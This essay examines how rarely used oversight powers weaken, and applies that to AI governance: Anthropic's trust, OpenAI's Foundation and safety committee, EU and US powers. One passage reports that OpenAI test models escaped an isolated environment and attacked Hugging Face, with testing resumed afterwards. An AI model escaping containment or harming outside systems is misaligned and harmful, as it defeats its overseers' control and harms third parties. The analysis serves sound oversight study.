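# Keeping rarely used oversight powers over AI competent, informed and legitimate

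## What rarely used oversight powers are and how disuse weakens them

A reserve power is a lawful power that everyone concerned expects its holder to use only in exceptional circumstances. Constitutions contain many of them. A British monarch may still refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, though none has done so since 1708. Central banks and nuclear inspectors also hold reserve powers, and companies and governments have lately created some over the development of artificial intelligence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors, and OpenAI's safety committee can hold back the release of a model. Holders of these powers get almost no practice at using them. When an exceptional case arrives, perhaps decades after the last one, they must hear of it in time, judge it correctly and get others to carry out their decision.

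A dormant emergency authority is a statutory power that lies unused until a government declares or finds an emergency. For example, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the US Federal Reserve to lend to businesses other than banks once its Board finds that circumstances are "unusual and exigent". A trustee body is a group of people who have no financial stake in an organisation but hold votes or vetoes over it to protect its stated purpose; Anthropic's trust is an example. Every such power has a holder (the person or body entitled to use it) and an overseen party (the company, government or agency against which the holder can use it). It usually also has a trigger, which is the condition that permits or requires the holder to consider acting.

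Regular regulation, by contrast, involves a steady stream of cases. A drug regulator or bank supervisor grants licences, sends inspectors, collects returns and imposes modest fines, and it learns from its mistakes because similar cases keep arising. One organisation can have both kinds of authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, routinely inspects sites that states have declared. It also has a reserve power to demand a special inspection, which can cover places a state has not declared.

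### Why a power may be meant to lie idle

An unused power can still work by being available. Suppose a company would gain *b* by releasing a model it ought to hold back, and would lose *L* if the holder of the power stepped in. Let *p* be the chance, as the company sees it, that the holder would step in and succeed. The company has reason to refrain when *p* × *L* is greater than *b*. The number of past interventions does not appear in this inequality. If *p* is high enough, the company never gives the holder cause to act, so the power goes unused.

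Frequent use also causes problems. A trustee body that removed directors whenever it disliked a decision would soon be making the decisions itself, which it is poorly equipped to do. Directors would clear their plans with it in advance, and it would need a staff as large as management's to assess those plans. It would also share responsibility for the conduct it exists to judge from outside.

Constitutional lawyers have long accepted that some powers are for rare occasions. Katz, in *Why Write?*, quotes the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, who compared the power to amend the US Constitution to "a monarch who slumbers and sleeps". Dicey thought that only the Civil War had roused it to serious action in ninety years. Katz, however, is writing about the desuetude of the same power, meaning its lapse through disuse. Both descriptions fit the same record. A long period without use is hard to interpret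 for any such power, because it could mean that the power deterred perfectly, that no occasion for it arose, or that it had stopped working.

### What a usable power requires

For *p* to be high, the holder needs information, competence and standing. It must learn that the trigger has occurred, and preferably have an information right, which is an enforceable entitlement to documents, briefings or access without the overseen party's consent. Competence is the ability to understand what it learns and to choose and carry out a sensible response. Standing is the acceptance by those affected that this holder may decide and should be obeyed.

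These do not add up in the way that a company's assets add up. They multiply. Say that a holder has a 90 per cent chance of learning about a serious breach, a 90 per cent chance of then reaching a sound decision, and a 90 per cent chance of getting its decision obeyed. It will succeed about 73 times in a hundred. Now let the last figure fall to 20 per cent. The holder succeeds about 16 times in a hundred, and perfect information would raise that only to 18. (The numbers are invented, and in real cases nobody can measure them this finely, but the structure is realistic.)

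Each weakness also leads to others. A holder without information cannot use its competence, and it loses standing if it acts on a bad guess. A holder without competence, perhaps because its members' skills have faded, has to ask the overseen party what the documents mean. If a holder lacks standing, the overseen party can ignore its requests for documents as well as its orders.

The IAEA before the 1991 Gulf War shows how a lack of standing can cause a lack of information. Iraq built up a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected the sites Iraq declared. The agency did not regard itself as a policeman, and it was wary of intelligence from member states. Leslie Thorne, a veteran British inspector, told the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* that if he had hinted at such a source eighteen months earlier, "my neck would have been wrung". The agency already had the legal right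 to demand special inspections, but it had little means of knowing where to carry them out.

### Vermeule's argument: how restraint becomes an obligation

Why should disuse make any of this worse? Adrian Vermeule of Harvard Law School took up the question in *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers* (2012). Atrophy is the loss of a power's practical force through disuse while it remains lawful on paper, and to see how it could happen one has to look at constitutional conventions, which Vermeule treated at length a year later in *Conventions in Court* (2013). A convention is an unwritten rule of political behaviour that people widely acknowledge and regularly follow from a sense of obligation. Applied to a power that nobody uses, the argument runs like this:

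1. The holder leaves the power alone, for reasons particular to each occasion.
2. After enough occasions the restraint is a regularity, and other people begin to plan on it.
3. The regularity acquires a sense of obligation. People come to believe that the holder ought not to use the power, and they would punish the holder for using it.
4. Using the power now costs more than it once did, although nobody has changed the law. The holder therefore uses it even less readily.
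5. Eventually the holder has the power on paper and cannot exercise it in practice.

The third step is the most important. Vermeule distinguishes action that is merely regular from action that people regard as obligatory. US presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but no sensible person would be outraged if one of them stopped. The framers of the US Constitution expected members of the Electoral College to vote independently, but by the middle of the nineteenth century electors had a firm duty to vote for their party's candidate. The sense of duty may be thin, resting on fear of public blame, retaliation by opponents or defeat at the polls, or thick, resting on the holder's sincere belief that political morality forbids the act. At the extreme, it no longer occurs to the holder that they could act.

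Vermeule finds that the dominant approach in Commonwealth countries lets judges recognise a convention but not enforce it. So a holder who revives a neglected power may well win in court, even if a convention has formed against using it. The punishment comes from voters, colleagues and the overseen party, and a legal opinion that the power is valid does not lessen it.

The royal veto is the usual example. On 11 March 1708 Queen Anne withheld her assent from a bill to settle the militia in Scotland. Her ministers had advised her to refuse because a French fleet carrying supporters of the rival Stuart claimant was on its way there, and they feared that the new force would prove disloyal. No later monarch has refused a bill, and this disuse gradually became an argument against using the veto. When George V was considering his position on Irish Home Rule in 1913, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith,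 reminded him that two centuries of tradition bound the monarch to act on ministers' advice. The law had not changed since Anne's reign, and Asquith relied instead on the veto's long disuse.

But disuse may have been as much a result of the monarch's loss of standing as a cause of it. Over the same two centuries, control of the government passed from the monarch to ministers who commanded a majority in the House of Commons. A monarch who vetoed their bills would have been overruling elected politicians, and would have lacked the standing to do so even if earlier monarchs had vetoed something every decade. Where the holder of a power has lost standing for some reason other than disuse, an occasional veto meant to keep the power alive would not restore that standing, and might well provoke people into abolishing the power.

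### Albert's stricter test, and the legal objection

Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment, uses a stricter definition of desuetude. In *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, he says it occurs when a codified constitutional rule stops binding political actors because of its conscious, sustained disuse and public repudiation. He classes it as an informal way of amending a constitution, in which the text remains but the rule no longer applies.

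Canada's founding constitution, for example, lets the federal government annul a provincial statute within a year of receiving it. Federal governments did this more than a hundred times after 1867, but stopped in 1943. The power remains in the constitution, but politicians have since disowned it so often, as an affront to the provinces, that a government that tried to use it would face a constitutional crisis.

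Albert's requirement of conscious disuse excludes a power that lay idle because nothing called for it, and his requirement of repudiation excludes one that people merely forgot to mention. A new trustee body that has gone five years without removing a director would therefore meet neither condition for desuetude. Atrophy in Vermeule's broader sense could still have begun, since a convention against using a power can form without anyone announcing it.

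Some American judges reject the idea that a public body can lose authority by not using it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* discusses a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett criticised a "use it or lose it" view of legislative authority. A legislature that does not regulate something may have chosen not to. Justice Antonin Scalia had earlier criticised the opposite idea, that a president could gain a power by exercising it unlawfully for long enough, and compared it to a squatter acquiring title to land. By contrast, Issacharoff and Morrison's *Constitution by Convention* holds that time-tested settlements between institutions play a significant and sometimes decisive part in determining what the law is.

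Even if Barrett is right that authority never lapses through disuse, the holder of a reserve power may still find that nobody obeys. A power can also survive in practice after losing its legal validity. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive actions, including declarations of national emergency, without the president's signature. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that Congress had failed to use the veto effectively against emergencies while it was lawful, and that the veto never really disappeared after the ruling.

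A power can also weaken because the overseen party finds a way around it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. *Historical Gloss and the Erosion of Constitutional Safeguards* (Gerhardt, 2025) describes how presidents have moved almost all binding international agreements into other legal forms that avoid this vote. President Clinton still submitted 23 treaties a year, and the number has kept falling since. The Senate uses its power less because presidents send it fewer treaties, not because it declines to act, so no amount of readiness on its part would change that.

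### Powers that came back

If disuse reliably destroyed powers, long-idle ones would not return. Some do.

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932. Over the next four years the Federal Reserve's regional banks made 123 loans under it, worth about $1.5 million in total, then none for more than seventy years. In March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to fail, the Board invoked the section to fund the firm over a weekend and then to support its sale to JPMorgan Chase. In September it authorised a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Market participants and counterparties accepted the money without questioning whether the power had lapsed.

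Several things had kept the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power usable. The Federal Reserve lent to banks every week under other sections, so it had the staff, the accounts and practice in valuing collateral. It also had information about firms that might need to borrow, because it supervised large banks and dealt daily with the main securities firms. The Board and Congress had also continued to think about the power. The Board made it available to savings institutions in 1966 and 1969, though nobody borrowed, and in 1991 Congress widened the collateral that the Federal Reserve could accept, with securities firms in mind. Even so, the power's first use in decades was awkward. The section required five votes, but the Board had only five members in office and one was unavailable, so the other four acted under an exception that Congress had added in 2002. Using the power also led Congress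 to narrow it. Many members objected to the rescue of individual firms, and a 2010 law restricted such lending to broad programmes with the Treasury secretary's prior approval. The Federal Reserve used the narrower power widely in the pandemic of 2020.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996, by contrast, still worked after fifteen years of near disuse. It lets Congress cancel an agency's new rule by simple majorities, on a timetable that a Senate minority cannot obstruct. Before 2017 Congress had succeeded with it once, in 2001, against a rule on workplace ergonomics. It then cancelled sixteen rules in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and more than a dozen in 2025. Earlier successes were rare because a president has to sign the resolution or Congress has to override a veto, and presidents seldom want to cancel their own agencies' rules; Barack Obama vetoed five such attempts. The Act is therefore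 useful mainly in the rare months after the White House changes party, when a new president and a majority in Congress are willing to cancel the last rules of the old administration.

*The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause and How to Revive It*, a chapter by Albert (2018), concerns a clause in Canada's constitution that allows a legislature to pass a law despite certain protected rights. Quebec invoked the clause in 2019 for its law on religious symbols, Ontario followed in 2021, and provincial governments have since treated it as an ordinary, if disputed, instrument. Restraint can depend on people remembering a convention against using a power, and Double Aspect's *Forget Me Not* (2026) introduces an article on the forgetting of Canadian constitutional conventions. Prakash and Sunstein (2025) mention the contested attempt that year to revive a "long-dormant" presidential power of impoundment,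 the refusal to spend money that Congress has voted.

The reason a power goes unused matters much more than how long it goes unused, so the simple form of the atrophy thesis, that a power decays in proportion to the years since its last use, is false. Section 13(3) and the Congressional Review Act went unused because the right circumstances did not arise, and when they did, the holder of each power had the votes, the staff or the money to act. Monarchs, however, left the royal veto unused on many occasions when they disliked a bill, and people came to expect that they would not use it.

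### The special inspections of the IAEA

The nuclear inspectors' case is harder because they did have occasion to use their power. Under its standard agreement with a state, the International Atomic Energy Agency may make a special inspection if the information it has, including the state's own explanations and the results of routine visits, is not enough for it to do its job. After the embarrassment in Iraq, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, told its board in December 1991 that the agency should start to use this neglected right. He had seen that the right was of little use without an office to compile information, so he also proposed creating one, according to the Los Angeles Times.

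The first case was Romania, whose post-communist government asked the agency in May 1992 to look into unreported plutonium separation experiments that scientists had carried out under Nicolae Ceausescu. Blix reported the results in September. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, recalled in an analysis for Harvard's Belfer Center that the affair "did not make headlines". The inspection showed that the procedure worked, but because Romania had requested it, it did not test what would happen when a state objected.

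The answer came within months. Inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, and the United States supplied more information, including satellite pictures. The agency wanted access to two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected held nuclear waste. Time's *Bomb Brigades* described the approaching confrontation as a chance for the agency to avoid a second Iraq. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, and the board backed him. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the case went to the UN Security Council. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and negotiated with the United States, but the inspectors did not get into the two buildings.

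The agency had done well on the three conditions. It had good information, read the evidence competently, and had its own board's support. But it lacked standing with the one government whose consent it needed in practice, and the Security Council did not make up for that.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria allowed one visit to the site in June 2008, then refused further access to it and to related places. The agency never asked for a special inspection. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) considered this close to a textbook case for one, and argued that the 1993 crisis with North Korea had left the agency "hesitant to ask for this access elsewhere", even where the facts plainly justified asking. Heinonen also urged an immediate special inspection. On this view, each time the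 agency passed up a special inspection, the next request looked more extreme, and governments with something to hide learned that they could refuse ordinary requests with few consequences.

It was arguably reasonable for the agency not to demand a special inspection in Syria. Syria would almost certainly have refused, and a second open refusal might have weakened the power more than not using it did. Israel had already wrecked the building and Syria had cleared the ground, so inspectors might have found little. The agency also felt that others had undercut it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that after the raid its director general complained that countries with information about a secret programme should have brought it to the agency. The agency could also act without a special inspection, as it did in June 2011, when its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and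 reported it to the Security Council. And since 1997 many states have accepted an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider routine access, so the agency has less need of its exceptional right in those countries. Syria had not brought such an agreement into force.

The last two points are good and explain part of the disuse without assuming that the power had decayed. The first is a weaker defence. If the agency did not ask because it expected a refusal, the power had lost its force against the very governments the agency needed it for. The report to the Security Council in 2011 did not restore that force, since the Council took no action and Syria did not open the sites.

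The agency used the power twice in two years, so the case does not support the idea that the power faded from disuse. The damage came from a use that failed in public, after which the refusing state faced too few consequences. This is evidence against using a power merely to stay in practice, because an attempt made without standing can do as much damage in a few weeks as disuse might do in decades.

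### Telling deterrence from decay

Vermeule points out that an outside observer cannot easily tell whether people follow a convention from fear or from conviction, because both groups behave alike and those who act from fear will often claim conviction. Likewise, a trustee body that has no need to act and one that no longer dares to act will both publish annual records showing zero uses of their powers. Counting uses is therefore a nearly worthless test of whether a body is still willing to act.

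It is more revealing to check whether anything happened that met the power's trigger or came close to it and, if so, whether the holder found out at the time, and from whom. A body whose minutes show that it considered acting, and why it decided against it, still has a working power. A body that learned of the event from a newspaper, or never discussed it, probably does not. If there were no such events, nobody knows whether the power still works.

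The overseen party's behaviour can also show whether a power still deters. If it does, managers ask the holder's view before they commit themselves, lawyers advise on whether a plan would trigger the power, and plans change as a result. Drafts and dated correspondence can show this even when the holder has never acted. If the power has decayed, the same people answer requests for documents late or not at all, without consequence, or they redesign their arrangements so that the holder's approval is never needed, as presidents did with treaties. Effort spent on avoiding a power is an ambiguous sign, because it shows that somebody still fears the power, but that fear will fade if the avoidance always succeeds.

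Maintenance also leaves evidence, such as updated procedures, filled vacancies, and decisions about who would draft the order and who would carry it out. It also matters whether the holder and the overseen party describe the power as available or as a relic. The clearest warning is open repudiation that the holder leaves unanswered, which is half of Albert's definition. In 2007, an observer could have concluded that the Board's power under section 13(3) would probably work, given the 1991 amendment, the two occasions in the 1960s when the Board had made the section available, and a staff that lent money every week. An observer of the IAEA in 2010 would have found that the agency had made no request, even though it knew a state was refusing access year after year.

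## Who holds such powers over AI now

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, people whose first duty is to the company's mission have the power to intervene. Anthropic gave them this power through a trust, and OpenAI through the non-profit it grew out of, under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Governments also have powers, but the European Union's took effect only in August 2026, and the American ones come from statutes that Congress wrote for wars and foreign threats. The exceptions in these arrangements matter because they determine what the overseen party can do when it disagrees.

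### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company expected to reach "key junctures" at which its decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic, and that it wanted directors with reasons to consider more than profit.

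The trust's power comes from a special class of stock called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, Class T generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on other stockholder business.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees at the time of the filing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth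 seat had been empty since August, when its occupant left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The seven founders control almost every other stockholder vote through a jointly owned company that holds the single share of Class F stock. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public stockholders divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. Class F disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three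 founders in it for 90 days, but Class T has no expiry date, so Anthropic evidently expects the trust to outlast its founders.

*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a TechCrunch report on the filing, describes one of the trust's four seats as that of a "designated" director, with different rules from the other three. When the trust appoints someone to this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Employees other than the founders will receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters.

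The trust's majority on the board is four to three, so it needs every seat it has, including the designated director's. Suppose the trust wants the board to hold back a model, but the designated director and the three directors elected by the founders want to release it. The trust can replace its other three directors as often as it likes and will still lose by four votes to three. To win, it has to replace the designated director. If the committee objects, the trust has to persuade the employees, whose own shares may fall in value if the release slips. It could avoid the employee vote by removing the director for misconduct, but merely favouring an early release is probably not misconduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

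Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's control of the board therefore legally allows an executive to sit on the body that may contest the trust's choices.

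The employee vote has some merit. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, a staff revolt helped reverse the decision within days. A formal vote is at least a more orderly way to find out whether employees will accept a change, and a trust that won one would have much better standing afterwards. But employees vote only when the nominating committee dislikes the trust's choice, and they have no similar way to overrule the founders' choice of directors.

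Even the four-to-three majority did not exist when Anthropic filed its prospectus. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan), three elected by stockholders, and a trust seat vacant since a resignation in May. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. So for at least five months, the chief executive of the company being overseen could have cast the deciding vote if the board split evenly. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

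### Who decides on an Anthropic release

Anthropic's trustees have no general right to approve models. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They influence a release mainly by advising the company and choosing the directors who supervise its executives. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, which probably overstates its power.

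Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, traces the decision through Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can proceed. The trust has a direct veto only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems create anyway. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the company's Risk Report.

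The veto is well placed, since any company in a race will find this argument attractive. Its weakness is that it comes from a company policy, while the power to elect directors is in the charter. The executives who want to proceed are also the first to judge how heavily their case relies on the argument. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

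The trust has appointed directors several times. In April 2026, for example, it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to Anthropic. There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director or refused to approve a Risk Report. Appointments are routine, and they provide little evidence about whether the trustees would dismiss someone they had chosen.

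### Whether stockholders can override the trust

Anthropic gave its stockholders a way around its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the beginning. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The article calls this third route "a kind of failsafe" and explains that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

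Anthropic did not give the size of the supermajority, and critics reasonably asked about it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, argued from the few public statements that stockholders might be able to override the trustees. If a handful of large investors could reach the threshold, the trust would survive only as long as they tolerated it. The post also drew attention to a provision that let the company and some groups of stockholders "enforce" the trust, whose meaning nobody outside could check. A later review of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably lay in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter had no clause that let stockholders override the trust, and converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent,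 so any override mechanism had to be in the agreement.

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus nineteen days later. According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until holders of 85 per cent of the common stock vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. The 2024 critics were therefore right that an override existed, but it is hard to use because anyone with slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes can block it. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. Their share of the votes is larger, because strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares. With a few allies, the founders could keep the trust in place even if every other investor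 voted to end it. They will be less able to do this if they keep their pledges to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that compared the two companies and rated Anthropic's governance model the better one, even though investors can terminate the trust. The 85 per cent threshold supports that judgment, at least with regard to the investors.

The agreement also partly settles who can enforce the trust by asking a court to make people follow its terms. Outside stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit, as Sharma explains. A tenth of the whole company would have cost about $150 billion at the valuation that Reuters expected before the flotation. The required stake would cost less because non-voting stock does not count, but almost no investor could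 afford it. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company each have separate rights to enforce the agreement. The company can therefore sue over the conduct of the trustees who oversee it, while an ordinary investor who thinks the trustees are neglecting their duty has to rely on somebody else to sue.

The charter that loops examined refers to a separate Voting Agreement, which was also unpublished at the time and which the trust appears to have signed. If that agreement commits the trust to electing particular people, or people of a particular kind, the trust has less freedom to choose than the charter suggests. Nobody has tested the employee vote. It is now a more plausible way to defeat the trust than the stockholder override that worried people in 2024, because it needs only a reluctant committee and a sympathetic workforce.

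### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's outside body has broader powers than Anthropic's, but its members are much closer to the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and about 26 per cent of the equity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the change in return for 20 commitments. California recorded these in a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware recorded nearly identical ones in a statement of no objection.

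Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole", so others may have it too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval for certain changes, including amending its mission, selling its main assets, and creating new stock that votes on directors. These rights depend on a special class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation can decide to give up.

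The power over individual models belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Without that provision, a company that writes the thresholds could avoid the committee's control by setting them generously. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

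Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. As Stokel-Walker explains, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or somebody he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene after that decision.

OpenAI's safety committee has intervened, though how forcefully is unclear. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, treats this testimony as evidence that the committee has used its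 authority. The testimony does show that the committee can cause delays, but asking for more data before finishing a review is part of regular oversight, and a request that management readily grants does not test the committee's power to compel. There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt against management's wishes, so this power appears to be unused. Kolter's testimony does at least show that the committee reads what it receives and sometimes says no, which is more than outsiders can establish about Anthropic's trustees.

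The Foundation's board could change the committee's authority, although it would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. Until September 2026 every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the company, and most still are. Most of the Foundation's directors would therefore be dismissing themselves if they dismissed the company's board. They would also be judging, as guardians of the mission, decisions they had approved as company directors. The memorandum requires annual training on these two sets of duties, which seems a modest remedy. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

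The attorneys general also hold a kind of reserve power. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of the company's mission, a reduction of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's statement requires the same notice, except for a headquarters move. California can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense and take disputes to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum does not give California a veto, so to stop a change it would have to persuade a judge, probably by relying on its general authority over charities. Both parties must consent to end the memorandum. One observer told Fortune that, if the structure made a stock market flotation difficult, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the deal.

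### How far OpenAI has kept its commitments

Not For Private Gain graded all 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as kept and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It considered three potentially broken, one partly kept and one uncertain, and left two undecided because their deadlines had not arrived. The lawyers found no commitment that OpenAI had plainly broken, although they had opposed the restructuring as "a major loss for the public" and had little reason to be generous.

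The first of the three doubtful commitments requires directors to consider only the mission in matters of safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. When the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed similar tests three days later. Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt that the company gives safety enough priority. The incident is weak evidence about the rule itself, because people who care only about safety can also misjudge a warning. Showing that the directors had weighed profits would require records of their discussions.

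The incident shows that the committee's power to halt a release is of little use if the harm occurs during testing. None of the decisions in June and July was about releasing a model. The committee oversees safety in development as well as deployment, so its authority may well cover a dangerous internal test. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

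The evidence is stronger on the second doubtful commitment, that the company must provide the Foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the Foundation oversee the company. That alone would not prove much, but Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", even though it can halt a release.

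The third concerns the promise that most of the company's directors will be independent. Altman is the only executive on the board, so OpenAI keeps the promise if "independent" means only that a director is not an executive. But David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The board itself decides which relationships compromise a director's independence.

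OpenAI seems to have since met one of the undecided commitments, which gave it until late October 2026 to find a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September and is only a non-voting observer of the company's board.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has powers over AI models that do not depend on a company's agreement. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with those duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

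The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Withdrawal would normally come at the end of a longer process. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and then evaluate the model, with outside experts if needed. A risk alert from an independent scientific panel can prompt the Office to start this process. The Office may next open a discussion with the provider, and if the provider offers promises, the Commission can make them binding. A provider can challenge the outcome at the EU's Court of Justice. Since the Office handles compliance questions all the time, its staff should get the regular practice that Anthropic's trustees lack.

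The power applies to the European market. If an American company used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratories in California, withdrawing the model from sale in Europe would not affect that use. The company could also choose to give up European customers for a while. Four months after the power took effect, there is too little experience to judge how the Commission would use it against a major developer.

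### Emergency statutes in the United States

No American statute expressly empowers the president to stop a company from training or releasing an AI model, but several dormant emergency powers could apply to parts of the industry.

The law US officials have turned to is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and collect information about industry. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the power to collect information to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

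In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic still refused, and the administration then chose other measures. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court.

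Hegseth wanted to make a developer supply a model with fewer restrictions. This is close to the purpose Congress designed the Act for, which is to get more out of industry in an emergency. A president who wanted less AI development might try to use the Act's allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a training run, but that would be a novel use and the company would surely sue. The episode also shows that a reserve power over AI can undermine a developer's own safety rules as easily as support them, depending on who holds it.

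The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut off an AI company's foreign customers or investors, but it is poorly suited to controlling an American company that serves Americans. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a war or threat of war. It is unsettled whether a data centre full of AI chips counts as such a facility. Under both laws, the president judges whether the emergency exists, and the main checks are the courts, Congress's ability to change the law, and the next election.

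### Proposals for a power to block models

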